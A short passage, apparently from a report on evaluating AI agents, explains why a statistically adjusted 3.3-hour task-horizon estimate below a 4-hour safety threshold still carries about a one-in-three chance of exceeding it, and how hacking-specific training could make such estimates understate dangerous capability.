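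For comparing many agents, the adjusted horizons should be closer to the truth on average, but they are riskier as a safety test. The adjusted estimate of 3.3 hours is below the developer's 4-hour threshold, yet on the same assumptions there is about a one-in-three chance that the true horizon is above the threshold. The developer should therefore base its decision on that probability, not on the best estimate. If the agent had special training in hacking, the usual spread of deviations would be a poor guide to its hacking ability, and the adjusted horizon could greatly understate a real and dangerous strength.
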